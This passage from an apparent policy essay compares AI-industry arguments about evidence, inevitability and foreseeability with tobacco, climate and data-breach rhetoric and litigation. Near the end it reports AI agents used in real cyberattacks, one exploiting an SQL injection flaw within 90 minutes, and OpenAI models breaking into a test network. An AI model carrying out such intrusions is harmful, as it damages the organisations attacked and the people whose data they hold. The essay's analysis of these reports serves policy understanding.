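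*Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* recounts how John Hill, the head of Hill & Knowlton, had persuaded the tobacco companies that funding science would serve them better than shunning it. Their advertisement, *A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers*, sounds reasonable. It says that experiments on mice were "not regarded as conclusive", but that nobody should lightly dismiss serious medical research. In a less high-minded memo written nine days after the Plaza meeting, Hill & Knowlton regretted that there was no way to "stop people from being interested in their health".

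PBS reported that after forty years and tens of millions of dollars, the committee's successor still hadn't found proof that smoking caused any disease. In 2006, federal judge Gladys Kessler ruled that the companies had "lied, misrepresented, and deceived the American public" for more than 50 years and had suppressed research, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy*.

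Casper and colleagues illustrate how familiar the argument for waiting is with three unlabelled quotations that are hard to tell apart, and they invite readers to guess the subject of each. One comes from a cancer doctor's 1965 testimony to Congress about smoking, one from a 1990 paper against climate action, and one from a 2024 letter in which members of Congress opposed California's SB 1047.

But the tobacco companies were denying evidence that already existed. By 1965 researchers had compared death rates among large numbers of smokers and non-smokers, and the US Surgeon General had reported that smoking caused lung cancer in men. The 2024 letter similarly said there was little scientific evidence that advanced models had caused mass casualties, but that was true. Its signatories wouldn't act until such evidence existed, which may be unwise but isn't dishonest. The tobacco comparison fits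 better where people have already been hurt, as in the lawsuits over suicides.

Anyone who wants legislators to wait for more evidence should be able to say which finding would end the wait, who is looking for it, and when they expect to have it. The tobacco companies never said what evidence would satisfy them. Newsom could have answered most of these questions in 2024, but a company that calls for more research while refusing researchers access to its data could not.

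### Future risks in place of doubt

AlgorithmWatch, a European non-profit that studies automated decisions, thinks AI companies have found a new strategy. In *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) argues that they talk about future harms rather than asking, as tobacco companies did, for more evidence of present ones. In early 2023, European politicians were discussing discrimination, deepfakes and other documented problems. Then executives began warning that AI could wipe out civilization, which made the documented problems look small and the companies look like the only ones able to control the danger. By September, the president of the European Commission was repeating the warning and praising voluntary rules.

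He doubts that the executives secretly agreed on this, and thinks they more likely noticed that the story worked. He also mentions that Meta and YouTube still used the older approach in court in March 2026, when they argued that the evidence was too weak to blame their products for addiction.

Some of his history is shaky. He says that Elon Musk had used the same trick before, promoting a proposed transport system called the hyperloop in 2013 to stop California's high-speed railway, but the state began building the railway two years later. He also says that American government documents from around 2016 never listed the collapse of society among AI's risks. However, an October 2016 White House report mentioned that superintelligent machines might cause human extinction, though it advised that such long-term concerns should have little effect on current policy. Officials had therefore heard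 of the danger before 2023, although they took it much more seriously by then.

Several companies asked for regulation, which is odd if their aim was to avoid it. In 2023 Altman proposed licences for the most capable models, and in 2026 Amodei asked for a government power to block releases. *Britain's AI testers return as calls for oversight widen* (Linford, 2026) reports that Microsoft called for outside checks in October, though these could be voluntary. This matters because tobacco companies promoted voluntary agreements partly to prevent binding laws, according to *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress*. Amodei's proposal is binding and would cover his own company.

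Kayser-Bril could answer that asking for a law commits a company to little until somebody drafts one. *Time* magazine reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied European officials to weaken the AI Act while its chief executive, Sam Altman, was publicly calling for global regulation. By 2025, Altman opposed the kind of testing he had once proposed. Amodei's list of dangers to test for includes biological weapons and loss of control but not discrimination, so his proposal would be consistent with the narrower claim that talk of future risks changes the subject.

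There is also some evidence against the claim that warnings about catastrophic AI distract from immediate harms. In three survey experiments with 10,800 people, published in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that headlines about catastrophic AI made people worry more about catastrophe but no less about immediate harms. This result may not apply to politicians, who can act on fewer issues than survey respondents can worry about. But the final AI Act kept its rules on uses such as hiring and added duties for the most powerful models, so in that case concern about the future seems to have led to more regulation.

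AI executives do not always focus on catastrophe. In October 2026, Altman told Politico that the world "should accept some bad things happening" in exchange for broad access to AI, according to *Altman sets AI's harm threshold as checking moves outward* (Linford, 2026). This is an ordinary cost-benefit argument that carmakers could have made in 1908.

### Uncertainty as a reason for caution

People who want stricter rules also cite unpredictability. The 2023 open letter calling for a pause said that not even the creators of the newest AI systems could "understand, predict, or reliably control" them. Its signatories relied on a version of the precautionary principle. The version governments adopted at Rio de Janeiro in 1992 says that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures.

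AI companies sometimes follow this principle themselves. According to Bengio and colleagues, several added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons, though nobody had shown that they would. The companies judged that some unnecessary refusals would do much less harm than an epidemic.

A stricter principle, that nobody may release a technology until they have proved it safe, would count against almost everything, including precautions. Delaying an AI system that designs drugs may also cause irreversible harm, since some patients will die before the drugs arrive. A campaigner who demands proof that a model is safe, but doesn't demand proof that a pause is safe, applies the standard of proof inconsistently.

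The same test applies to sceptics. Narayanan and Kapoor have written that estimating the probability of catastrophe from human-level AI isn't meaningful, because there are no past cases to learn from. If they are right, nobody can say that the probability is 20 percent or that it is low enough to ignore.

### When waiting is worth it

A government that has to guess can at least work out which guesses matter. Suppose a new AI product has a 20 percent chance of being dangerous, in which case it does $4 billion of damage a year. A rule would prevent all the damage but cost $1 billion a year in lost benefits. In two years, a study will establish whether the product is dangerous, and the government will keep, adopt or drop the rule accordingly.

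Adopting the rule now costs $2 billion over those two years. Waiting costs 20 percent of $8 billion, or $1.6 billion on average, so waiting is better. This assumes the damage stops as soon as the government adopts the rule. If the product is a model that anyone can download, the damage might continue for another ten years. Waiting would then cost 20 percent of $48 billion, or $9.6 billion on average, so adopting the rule now is better.

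It could also require the company to report incidents, which would cost $100 million but show whether the product is dangerous after one year instead of two. The table compares the average costs. It excludes the cost of the rule after the second year if the product proved dangerous, because every option would then include that cost.

| | Damage stops with the rule | Damage continues for ten more years |
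|---|---|---|
| Adopt the rule now and drop it if the product proves safe | $2.0 billion | $2.0 billion |
| Wait two years | $1.6 billion | $9.6 billion |
| Require reports and decide after one year | $1.1 billion | $9.1 billion |
| Adopt the rule now, with no way to drop it for ten years after the study | $10.0 billion | $10.0 billion |

Requiring reports is the best choice when the damage is reversible, as Casper and colleagues would expect. Reports prevent little irreversible damage, because they arrive after the model has been released. Process rules such as reporting requirements are therefore not enough for harms of this kind.

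People who disagree about whether the chance of danger is 10 or 20 percent should still make the same choice between adopting the rule now and waiting, provided they agree on whether the damage can be undone. If the damage is reversible, adopting the rule now is better only when the chance of danger is above 25 percent. If the damage lasts ten more years, a chance of about 4 percent is enough.

Advocates of waiting fear the case in the last row of the table, where the government can't drop a mistaken rule, and the history of the email law suggests that they are right to. In that case, waiting is slightly better than acting, even when the damage is irreversible. Some rules would also prevent the study, since nobody can observe how people use a banned product. Supporters of an early rule could meet much of this objection by giving the rule an expiry date and allowing supervised trials.

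## Comparison with climate rhetoric

Oil companies, like the tobacco companies before them, spent years emphasizing doubts about the science before their argument changed. According to Inside Climate News' *From Denial to Ambiguity*, ExxonMobil began to shift in the early 2000s from obscuring climate science to subtler messages. A common industry message is that fighting poverty takes more energy, so economic growth depends on fossil fuels. Someone can accept everything climate scientists say and still use this argument to oppose large cuts in oil use.

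The AI debate is closer to this second stage. Few people in it deny that AI is improving, and much of the argument is about whether anyone can slow it down or should try.

### Four ways to argue for delay

*Discourses of climate delay* (Lamb, Mattioli and colleagues, 2020) sorts arguments for delaying climate action into four groups containing 12 types. The team of ten listed arguments from their own expertise, then refined the list using testimony to the Massachusetts legislature and news coverage from Germany, Britain, Norway and the United States. Each group contains arguments for answering "no" to a different question, and each has at least one counterpart in AI policy debates.

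| Group | Question | Climate example | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redirect responsibility | Is it our job to act? | The politician Nigel Farage objected to closing British smelters and refineries when Britain produced 1.8 percent of the world's carbon dioxide. | Amodei wrote in January 2026 that if companies in democracies held back, authoritarian countries would carry on. |
| Push non-transformative solutions | Are big changes necessary? | Germany's Free Democrats praised efficiency but refused to "prescribe sustainable behaviour through regulations". | Altman asked the Senate in 2025 for regulation "that does not slow us down". |
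| Emphasize the downsides | Is action worth the cost? | An official of the Massachusetts Petroleum Council warned of starvation if fossil fuel use ended "tomorrow". | Altman told the same hearing that compulsory vetting before release would be "disastrous". |
| Surrender | Is it still possible? | An opinion article in *The New Yorker* said that to prepare for a climate apocalypse, "we need to admit that we can't prevent it". | Dally told senators in 2023 that the AI genie was already out of the bottle. |

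The closest match is in the first group. Lamb and colleagues quote an Australian politician who said that if his country stopped emitting, others would emit more. AI developers make the same "someone else will" argument. Farage's version has the same flaw. Countries that each emit less than 2 percent of the world's carbon dioxide together emit roughly a third of it. If they all used his excuse, no one would take responsibility for that third.

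The second group is harder to apply to AI. Warming stops only when net carbon dioxide emissions fall to about zero, so people can judge whether a climate policy falls short. Nobody has a comparable figure for AI, and calling a testing law "non-transformative" assumes that more drastic action is needed, which the two sides dispute.

One type in the last group, "doomism", has no clear counterpart among the major camps in AI policy. Doomists say that catastrophe is already unavoidable and that people can only adapt. MIRI sounds almost as pessimistic, but it warns of extinction, which people could not adapt to, and it wants governments to build an off switch.

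Lamb and colleagues say that their study doesn't show how often people use these arguments or whether the arguments work. They also accept that many of the arguments are partly true and that people may make them in good faith, so an AI executive's argument isn't wrong just because it is on their list. In their view, an argument becomes a tactic for delay when it misrepresents the problem, for instance by implying that action is impossible. It helps to ask whether someone who raises an obstacle also looks for a way round it. Amodei eventually did. His September plan included coordinating with the authoritarian countries he had cited as an obstacle in January.

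Stern (2020) replied in *Well-meaning discourses of climate delay* that some advocates of climate action also cause delay by insisting on transformational change and rejecting smaller steps. An AI campaigner who opposed a testing law because it fell short of a complete halt would risk the same mistake.

### "Risk" and "demand"

*Rhetoric and frame analysis of ExxonMobil's climate change communications* (Supran and Oreskes, 2021) examines 180 of the company's texts about climate change. These include scientific papers, internal documents and *New York Times* advertorials, which are paid advertisements in the style of opinion articles. Supran and Oreskes used software to find words that were unusually common in one set of texts compared with another, and to group words that tended to appear together into topics. They also read the advertorials to identify their frames.

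Supran and Oreskes found that in public ExxonMobil overused some terms, including "risk" and "demand", and avoided others. According to DeSmog's *New Study Decodes ExxonMobil's 'Modern' Climate Misinformation* (2021), "risk" was the word that the company's flagship reports tied most closely to climate change. Supran and Oreskes argue that the word makes warming sound less real and less serious. For example, a homeowner warned of a "risk of flooding" will react differently from one told that there is water in the kitchen.

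Talk of consumer "demand" makes customers look responsible for the burning of oil, with the company merely supplying what they need. Forecasts of rising demand also imply that the rise is inevitable, although fuel taxes, better trains and cheap solar panels can change demand. Supran and Oreskes expected the industry to use the argument about customers' responsibility against lawsuits too. OpenAI's answer to the Raine family's lawsuit is similar in one respect, because OpenAI argues that the user's own misuse contributed to his death.

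Word counts are easier to check than a researcher's impression of a text, but they are weak evidence of dishonesty. Scientific papers and newspaper advertisements use different words for innocent reasons, and climate scientists routinely talk about "risk". In AI debates the word often has the opposite effect, because someone who speaks of "existential risk" is usually trying to alarm people who had assumed they were safe. In either field, calling something a risk is misleading when the speaker knows it has already happened.

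### What Exxon's scientists predicted

Better evidence came in 2023, when Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, in *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, compared the company's private forecasts with later temperatures. According to CNN's *Exxon accurately predicted global warming from 1970s*, they examined more than 100 reports by company scientists from 1977 to 2014 and found 12 documents with projections. Between 63 and 83 percent of the projections were consistent with later warming. The projections averaged about 0.2°C of warming per decade.

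Supran and colleagues also gave each projection a skill score, on which 100 percent is a perfect forecast and zero is no better than assuming that the temperature won't change. A forecast of 0.15°C of warming a decade would score 75 percent if the world actually warmed by 0.20°C a decade. Exxon's projections averaged 72 percent, and the best scored 99. In a summary for a scientific conference, Rahmstorf, Supran and Oreskes (2023) add that these projections were at least as skilful as those of academic and government scientists. Exxon's scientists had also correctly rejected the idea of a coming ice age and predicted when human-caused warming would become detectable.

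Supran, quoted in Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *New study in 'Science' puts a number on what Exxon knew* (2023), says that in public Exxon exaggerated uncertainties, criticized climate models and feigned ignorance about when, or whether, human-caused warming would be measurable. The comparison between Exxon's private and public statements meets the conditions of the audience test much better than the word counts do, because the statements covered the same subject and the private ones included dates and numbers.

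The company's scientists made or reported these projections at the time, and outside experts were getting similar results, so executives had little reason to dismiss them. This matters more than how accurate the forecasts had proved by 2023, which nobody could have known in 1982. Hiding a forecast would have been just as dishonest if the world had warmed half as fast.

In Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Pressure on Exxon Over Climate Change Intensifies With New Documents*, a spokesman defends Exxon by saying it isn't credible to suggest the company had "definitive knowledge" of human-caused climate change before the world's scientists did. Exxon probably wasn't ahead of them, but a company can mislead the public about something that scientists elsewhere also know.

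For a chatbot, the equivalent would be a company's internal estimate, made before release, of how many conversations in a million would encourage self-harm, together with a public statement that nobody could estimate this. No such pair of documents has become public in the lawsuits over suicides. Later plaintiffs may find such an estimate, because OpenAI now forecasts rates of misbehaviour before it releases a model.

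### Foreknowledge in court

Massachusetts sued Exxon in 2019 under its consumer protection law, alleging that what the company said about climate change differed from what it knew. The state's highest court refused to dismiss the case in 2022 (Common Dreams, *'Resounding Victory'*, 2022). *New Documents Add to Evidence in Climate Deception Case Against ExxonMobil* (Kusnetz, 2026) describes court filings with previously undisclosed documents about the company's internal deliberations.

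Even when a company's own files prove what it knew, a plaintiff has to show that a particular statement was misleading in a way that mattered to the people who relied on it. New York's attorney general took Exxon to trial in 2019, alleging that it had misled investors about how it accounted for the future costs of climate change. The state dropped its fraud claims at the end of the trial, and the judge rejected the rest.

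Dozens of states and local governments want oil companies to help pay for the damage from climate change, but according to the legal blog Legal Planet, none of their cases has gone to trial. The city and county of Boulder, Colorado, sued Exxon and Suncor in 2018, alleging that the companies knowingly altered the climate while concealing the dangers of their products. Colorado's supreme court let the case continue in 2025 by five votes to two.

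The companies then went to the US Supreme Court, where they argue preemption, the principle that federal law can override state law. They say states have no power to award damages for the effects of worldwide emissions, an argument that would apply even if the companies had foreseen everything. At the hearing on 5 October 2026, Justice Brett Kavanaugh worried that any manufacturer or business could face such a suit, while Chief Justice John Roberts pointed out that state courts already hear many cases with nationwide reach (Whitehurst and Daly, 2026, *Supreme Court weighs local governments' climate change lawsuits*).

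Reporters had different impressions. Roll Call's *State climate suits face skeptical Supreme Court* (2026) described a majority as doubting Boulder's case, while ABC News' *Justices divided over climate change case and liability for oil producers* (2026) described a court looking for consensus. The justices had apparently not ruled by early December, and they may decide that it is too soon for them to hear the case.

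Internal documents may also help plaintiffs with preemption. On 2 November a judge in Oregon denied all but one of more than 20 motions to dismiss a suit in which Multnomah County (2026) seeks over $51 billion from fossil fuel companies and trade groups. By the county's account, the judge reasoned that the case was about the defendants' alleged misrepresentations and failures to warn, and that emissions were only a link in the chain of causes. The federal Clean Air Act regulates emissions but not what companies tell the public. Alejandro Camacho, a law professor writing for Legal Planet, thinks claims of deception could therefore survive a narrow Supreme Court ruling for the oil companies. A broad ruling would end several dozen cases.

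Camacho also warns that a broad ruling could become a model for keeping other widespread, cross-border harms out of state courts. AI's effects on employment might fit that description, but a chatbot's conversations with one teenager wouldn't. Families suing AI companies also have a simpler case to prove, with one product and a transcript, whereas Boulder has to link its fires and floods to two of the many companies that sell fossil fuels. But if Congress passes a national AI law, AI companies may well argue that it overrides state lawsuits, and plaintiffs could then spend years litigating that question before any jury considers what the companies knew.

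### Westervelt and the things that really are inevitable

The climate journalist Amy Westervelt thinks people use the word "inevitable" to excuse giving up. In *The Unbearable Bleakness of "Inevitability"*, Westervelt (2026) complains that supposedly sensible people have told her all her life that catastrophes such as nuclear war, climate change and now an AI takeover are inevitable. She finds this more galling than denial, because these people know the crisis is real and still won't try to prevent it.

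Her main climate example is overshoot, the idea that the world can warm by more than 1.5°C above pre-industrial levels and then use technology to cool down again. She reports that the United Nations Environment Programme announced in September 2026 that overshoot was locked in, and that it described carbon removal in much the same way, although carbon removal has never worked on the necessary scale. She writes that people have been calling both inevitable for a decade, often because they have an interest in making it true. She sees the same pattern in AI and asks, "Why not cancel both?", since data centres are increasing fossil fuel use.

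Westervelt is right that such predictions can be self-fulfilling. A government that counts on removing carbon later has less reason to cut emissions now. A power company that believes forecasts of AI's growth may build a gas plant that will run for thirty years, making both AI and warming harder to slow.

But some of the claims she objects to are true. Carbon dioxide stays in the air so long that the roughly 1.4°C of warming so far will last for centuries unless people remove some of the gas. Sea levels will keep rising for centuries even if emissions stop tomorrow. These are inevitability claims in the strict sense, because no choice about emissions can now prevent either outcome.

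The claim that warming above 1.5°C is "locked in" is a forecast about human choices, though a very safe one. According to estimates from 2025, the world could emit another 130 to 170 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide and still have an even chance of staying below that level. The world emits about 42 billion tonnes a year, so it would have had to cut emissions steadily to zero within six to eight years. This was physically possible, but no government was planning anything close to it.

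Climate fatalism fails the inference test because, even if warming can't be held to 1.5°C, it won't necessarily reach 3°C, and each tenth of a degree avoided will reduce the damage. People who say the AI genie is out of the bottle risk a similar mistake if they treat models that nobody has built yet as inevitable.

Westervelt overstates her case when she says that people who accept a crisis as inevitable must believe they will be spared. Someone on a low-lying island can expect the sea to submerge their village without believing they will be spared. Her essay advertises her book about how industries spread ideas like inevitability, so she too has an interest in promoting the argument.

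### How AI differs

Climate scientists had one main quantity to predict, global temperature, which anyone with enough thermometers could check. Most experts also agreed on the cause of warming by the time oil companies were sowing doubt. AI has no equivalent measure, and AI researchers disagree widely about the largest dangers. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 of them by Katja Grace and colleagues, between 38 and 51 percent, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10 percent chance that advanced AI would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction. A company that calls this danger uncertain is describing expert opinion accurately, but an oil company that called warming uncertain in 2000 was not. The comparison works better for harms that developers can count, such as dangerous replies from a chatbot.

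Leading AI companies have also done nearly the reverse of what Exxon did. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, so it would be odd to accuse them of hiding that risk. They could still play down smaller harms for which they might be liable, and critics such as Kayser-Bril suspect that talk of extinction helps them do so. But to prove that they had played down those harms, a plaintiff would need documents about those harms in particular.

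In one respect, concealment would do more damage in AI than in the climate debate. Universities and governments made climate forecasts about as good as Exxon's, so the public could learn the same facts from them. Outsiders can't test an AI model that its developer hasn't released or shown them. If the developer finds a serious danger in such a model and keeps quiet, independent scientists may not know about it.

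## Comparison with cybersecurity rhetoric

Companies that lose customers' data to hackers often argue both that a breach was inevitable, because every company gets hacked eventually, and that nobody could have predicted this particular attack. American judges and regulators had been responding to both claims long before the first lawsuits over chatbots.

### "When, not if"

The usual inevitability claim in cybersecurity is that a breach is a matter of "when, not if". In 2012 Robert Mueller, then director of the FBI, told a security conference that every company had already been hacked or would be one day. Wohlsen (2012) noted in *FBI director* that rising interest in cyber-defence could mean good business for many in the audience.

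The saying "when, not if" is true of almost any risk that never falls to zero, given enough time. A company with a 5 percent chance of a breach each year has a 64 percent chance of at least one in 20 years. For a company with a 20 percent chance each year, the figure is 99 percent. Both can say "when, not if", but their customers care about how often breaches happen, which is about once in 20 years for the first company and about once in five for the second.

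Engineers use the claim that breaches are inevitable to plan for failure. In *Embracing a Zero Trust Security Model* (2021), the US National Security Agency tells network designers to assume that a breach "is inevitable or has likely already occurred". It therefore advises them to give each user and device only the access it needs, divide the network into sections and watch for unusual activity. A hacker who takes over one employee's computer can then reach that employee's files but not the whole company's. This approach takes a lot of work, and the agency's *Zero Trust Implementation Guideline Primer* (2026) refers to 152 separate activities.

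Security firms use the same idea to sell products, much as other companies tell customers to adopt AI or be left behind. Darktrace's *State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), based on a survey of more than 1,500 professionals, describes AI-driven attacks as "harder to detect than anything they've seen before". Palo Alto Networks writes in *The Dawn of the Autonomous Agent* that one espionage campaign run by AI agents "completely changes the dynamics of cyberwarfare". Anthropic, whose model the spies used, reported that they targeted about 30 organizations, breached a few, and relied mostly on ordinary open-source hacking tools.

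A company may well need what cybersecurity firms sell, but the certainty of an attack doesn't show that a particular product would help. If a breach is inevitable, no product can prevent it, so the seller has to show how much its product would delay the breach or reduce the damage.

After a break-in, the saying can become an excuse, because it makes the loss look unavoidable. The three uses are easiest to tell apart by what the speaker concludes.

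| Use | "A breach is inevitable, so..." | What to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering advice | "...limit what an intruder can reach." | Who will do this, and by when? |
| Sales argument | "...buy our product." | How much does it reduce the chance or cost of a breach? |
| Excuse | "...don't blame us." | What did you do about it beforehand? |

### "Too sophisticated to foresee"

The companion claim is that the attack was too sophisticated for anyone to have expected it. "Sophisticated" can describe the attackers or the way they got in, and companies benefit from confusing the two, because even skilled attackers can get in through a simple weakness that the company could have fixed.

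In 2015, the health insurer Anthem announced that hackers had stolen nearly 79 million people's records. Its chief executive called the breach a "very sophisticated external cyber attack". Investigators for state insurance regulators thought the hackers were probably working for a foreign government, but traced the break-in to an employee who had opened a fraudulent email. Anthem's excuse had some merit, since the investigators also found its precautions reasonable. Federal health officials disagreed, and in 2018 Anthem paid $16 million to settle their allegations, which included inadequate limits on access to its data.

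### Equifax

The credit-reporting company Equifax announced on 7 September 2017 that criminals had exploited "a U.S. website application vulnerability" to access files on about 143 million Americans. It did not mention that the flaw was publicly known. Six days later it said the flaw was in Apache Struts, a free package for building websites. A fix had been available since March. In October Richard Smith, who had just resigned as chief executive, told Congress that one employee had failed to pass on the instruction to install the fix.

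Official investigators found many more failures. According to SecurityWeek, House of Representatives committee staff found that the flaw became public on 7 March 2017 and that the Department of Homeland Security alerted Equifax the next day. The company's security team told more than 400 people to install the fix. But eSecurity Planet's *The IT Security Mistakes that Led to the Equifax Breach* quotes a Government Accountability Office (GAO) finding that the mailing list was out of date and the people responsible for the vulnerable system never got the message. Equifax also scanned its systems for the flaw and missed it.

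Hackers were quicker and began scanning Equifax's systems within two days of the announcement, according to HSToday. The theft began in May and lasted 76 days, during which the hackers sent at least 9,000 queries to 51 databases (House staff counted 48). A device meant to inspect the encrypted traffic wasn't working because its digital certificate had expired months earlier. Staff noticed the intruders when they renewed the certificate in July.

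GAO's *Data Protection* (2018) puts the number of victims of the Equifax breach at 145.5 million or more and names the poor separation of databases as one of four major factors. Equifax had therefore failed to design its systems on the assumption that they would be breached, which is the engineering version of "when, not if", as well as to keep its software up to date. According to Petersen's *Equifax Acknowledges IT Shortcomings in GAO Audit Report on 2017 Data Breach* (2018), Equifax officials later acknowledged to the GAO that they had missed the software flaw and misconfigured a crucial security system.

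The Equifax hackers didn't need an army's resources to get in, because the flaw and the method of exploiting it were public. They may still have been very capable. In 2020 American prosecutors charged four members of the Chinese military, who had allegedly hidden their tracks by using 34 servers in nearly 20 countries. For practical purposes, though, the danger was that someone would exploit a known flaw on a public website if the company left it open for two months. Equifax had foreseen this well enough to require staff to fix critical flaws within 48 hours.

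Equifax also made money from the fear of data theft by selling identity protection. Three weeks before the announcement, when Smith already knew about the intrusion, he told an audience that fraud was "a huge opportunity" for the company.

In July 2019 Equifax agreed to pay at least $575 million to settle with federal regulators and most states, without admitting wrongdoing. Of this, $300 million went to a fund for consumers, $175 million to states and territories, and $100 million to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Equifax would add up to $125 million if the fund ran out, for a maximum of $700 million. About 147 million people were affected, so the minimum came to roughly $3.90 each. People who already had credit monitoring could claim up to $125 in cash, but regulators had set aside only $31 million for these payments, enough to pay 248,000 people in full.

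### How courts and regulators have answered

*Dittman v. UPMC*, a Pennsylvania case, is the leading decision on whether companies must protect data from criminals. Thieves stole the records of about 62,000 current and former employees of UPMC, a Pittsburgh health system, and used some of them to file false tax returns. In 2017 an appeals court accepted that breaches are generally foreseeable but ruled for UPMC. The court saw no need to make employers pay for better security when nothing could prevent breaches altogether.

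Pennsylvania's Supreme Court reversed that decision in 2018. It reasoned that UPMC had required employees to hand over the data and, according to their complaint, stored it on internet-connected computers without adequate protection. The court found that this created a risk of theft, so the thieves' crime didn't remove UPMC's duty of care. The lower court had treated the inevitability of breaches as a reason to expect less from employers, even though employers can limit the size of breaches they can't prevent.

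A more recent federal decision, *Ramirez v. Paradies Shops* (2023), concerned how much a victim must know to sue. Hackers had stolen employees' Social Security numbers from an airport retailer, and a trial judge in Georgia dismissed a former employee's negligence claim. The appeals court revived it, reasoning that a large company that allegedly kept so many unencrypted numbers on an internet-accessible system could have foreseen an attack. The court didn't expect a former employee to know the details of the company's security history before seeing its documents. Neither ruling established that the company involved had been careless, and courts in some other states have refused to recognize any duty to protect data.

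One breach may be bad luck, but it makes the next one easier to foresee. The Federal Trade Commission used its power over unfair business practices to sue the hotel company Wyndham after hackers broke into its systems three times in 2008 and 2009, which led to $10.6 million in fraudulent charges. A federal appeals court let the case continue in 2015, saying that, at least after the second attack, it should have been "painfully clear" to Wyndham that a court could find its security inadequate.

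The law doesn't require perfect security. The commission has said that a breach alone doesn't prove a violation, and that "reasonable" security depends on how sensitive the data are, how large the business is and what better protection would cost. Tschider warns in *Locking Down “Reasonable” Cybersecurity Duty* that companies may not understand which practices a court will accept. A federal appeals court had a similar concern in 2018, when it threw out an order requiring the laboratory LabMD to run a "reasonably designed" security programme because the order was too vague to enforce. California's attorney general was more specific in 2016, saying that a company lacks reasonable security if it omits any relevant item from a published list of 20 basic controls.

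The certainty that attacks will happen can strengthen a company's duty to take care, because it raises the expected loss that the company must weigh against the cost of a precaution. Suppose a company holds ten million records, and each stolen record does $10 of harm. Splitting the database into ten sections, so that an intruder can reach only one, would prevent $90 million of harm per break-in. If the chance of a break-in is 2 percent a year, the precaution is worth up to $1.8 million a year. At 20 percent, it is worth up to $18 million. A company that calls breaches inevitable is therefore arguing that it should have spent more on limiting the damage from them. The claim does weaken the case for some other precautions, such as securing one entry point when hackers would soon find another.

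Companies may still spend too little, because much of the harm falls on other people. In passages quoted on TeachPrivacy, the law professors Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog call identity theft "a product of deliberate carelessness" and argue that it is often cheaper for companies to expose people to it than to prevent it. Jones Day's *Stopping Data Breaches Will Require Help from Governments* (2019) argues instead that companies should bear less of the burden and governments more. The law firm's argument is reasonable for attacks by foreign armies, which no retailer can deter, but the government had warned Equifax about the flaw two months before the theft began.

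### Cyber-doom

Officials and security firms have also exaggerated what hackers can do. People have warned of an "electronic Pearl Harbor" since 1991, and in 2012 the US defence secretary, Leon Panetta, warned that attackers could derail trains loaded with lethal chemicals. Sean Lawson, a communication scholar, calls such stories cyber-doom scenarios. In *Beyond Cyber-Doom* (2013), he used evidence from past disasters to test their assumption that society would collapse if it lost computers or electricity. Military theorists before the Second World War predicted that bombing cities would cause mass panic and quickly break civilian morale, but it did neither. When a blackout cut off about 50 million people in the United States and Canada in 2003, there was little panic. Disaster researchers have found that people mostly stay calm and help one another.

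This evidence is indirect, because none of these disasters was a cyberattack, but later attacks mostly fit Lawson's argument. In 2015 hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, and engineers restored it within about six hours by operating equipment by hand. Lawson's evidence is about how societies cope, though, and an attack can be very expensive without causing a collapse. The White House estimated that the 2017 NotPetya attack did $10 billion of damage.

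Exaggerating cyber threats can make ordinary carelessness look excusable, since people don't expect a credit bureau to stop an attacker that can bring down a country. It also draws attention away from common failures like an outdated mailing list.

### AI-assisted attacks in 2026

AI has given companies a new reason to call attacks unforeseeable. On 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. Many attacks combined cheap open models with software that security testers had built to find weaknesses. The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but none of the weaknesses they exploited was new. The agency's officials wrote that good practice could prevent "nearly everything the NCSC has seen", according to *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*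 (Johnson, 2026).

Johnson also describes an attack on a healthcare organization in Argentina. The hacker named the target and asked the AI agent for a way in, without explaining how to look for one. Within 90 minutes the agent had found and exploited an SQL injection flaw, which lets an outsider send commands to a database through an input such as a search box. The agent's speed was new, but programmers have known about this kind of flaw since the 1990s.

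The NCSC's account conflicts with part of the sales pitch. Darktrace's survey described AI-driven attacks as unusually hard to detect, but the NCSC called the attacks it had seen noisy and easy to spot (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). They may be describing different attacks, since Darktrace's respondents also mentioned personalized ones, which probably include fraudulent emails. The NCSC also can't count attacks that nobody noticed, and it warned that later tools might be stealthier.

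A preventable incident may still be difficult or disruptive to prevent. Johnson mentions American outages that seem to have resulted partly from companies rushing to fix flaws that AI had found. A company that delays a fix for three days to test it may be making a reasonable choice, unlike one that loses track of the fix for months.

A week later the centre's tone was more urgent. In *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), it responded to a test in which two OpenAI models broke into a well-protected simulated company network that had no planted way in. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) quotes the centre as saying it is "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some British company networks. The centre also advised fixing internet-facing systems within hours, and said that any risk analysis from 2025 or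 earlier was probably out of date. It cautioned that the test didn't prove AI could reliably break into any well-protected organization. Nobody was defending the network during the test, and a setup error gave the models extra access.

The two assessments are compatible, because the first describes past attacks, mostly with cheaper models, and the second describes what the strongest models can do with their safeguards off. Together they will make it harder to call the next AI-assisted attack unforeseeable. The NCSC had already forecast in 2025 that AI tools would very probably enable more people to break into networks. On 3 November 2026 its chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents because AI can exploit long-tolerated weaknesses at scale (Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

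### Where AI developers differ

The comparison fails in an important way when an AI system causes harm without an attacker. Equifax was careless, but it was also the victim of a crime. Its attackers chose when to strike, and the company could not repeatedly test their behaviour beforehand. An AI developer trains the system, can test its behaviour before release, and decides when to release it and what it can control. "Nobody could have anticipated this" is therefore usually a weaker excuse for a developer than for a hacked company, at least for behaviour that testing would have revealed.

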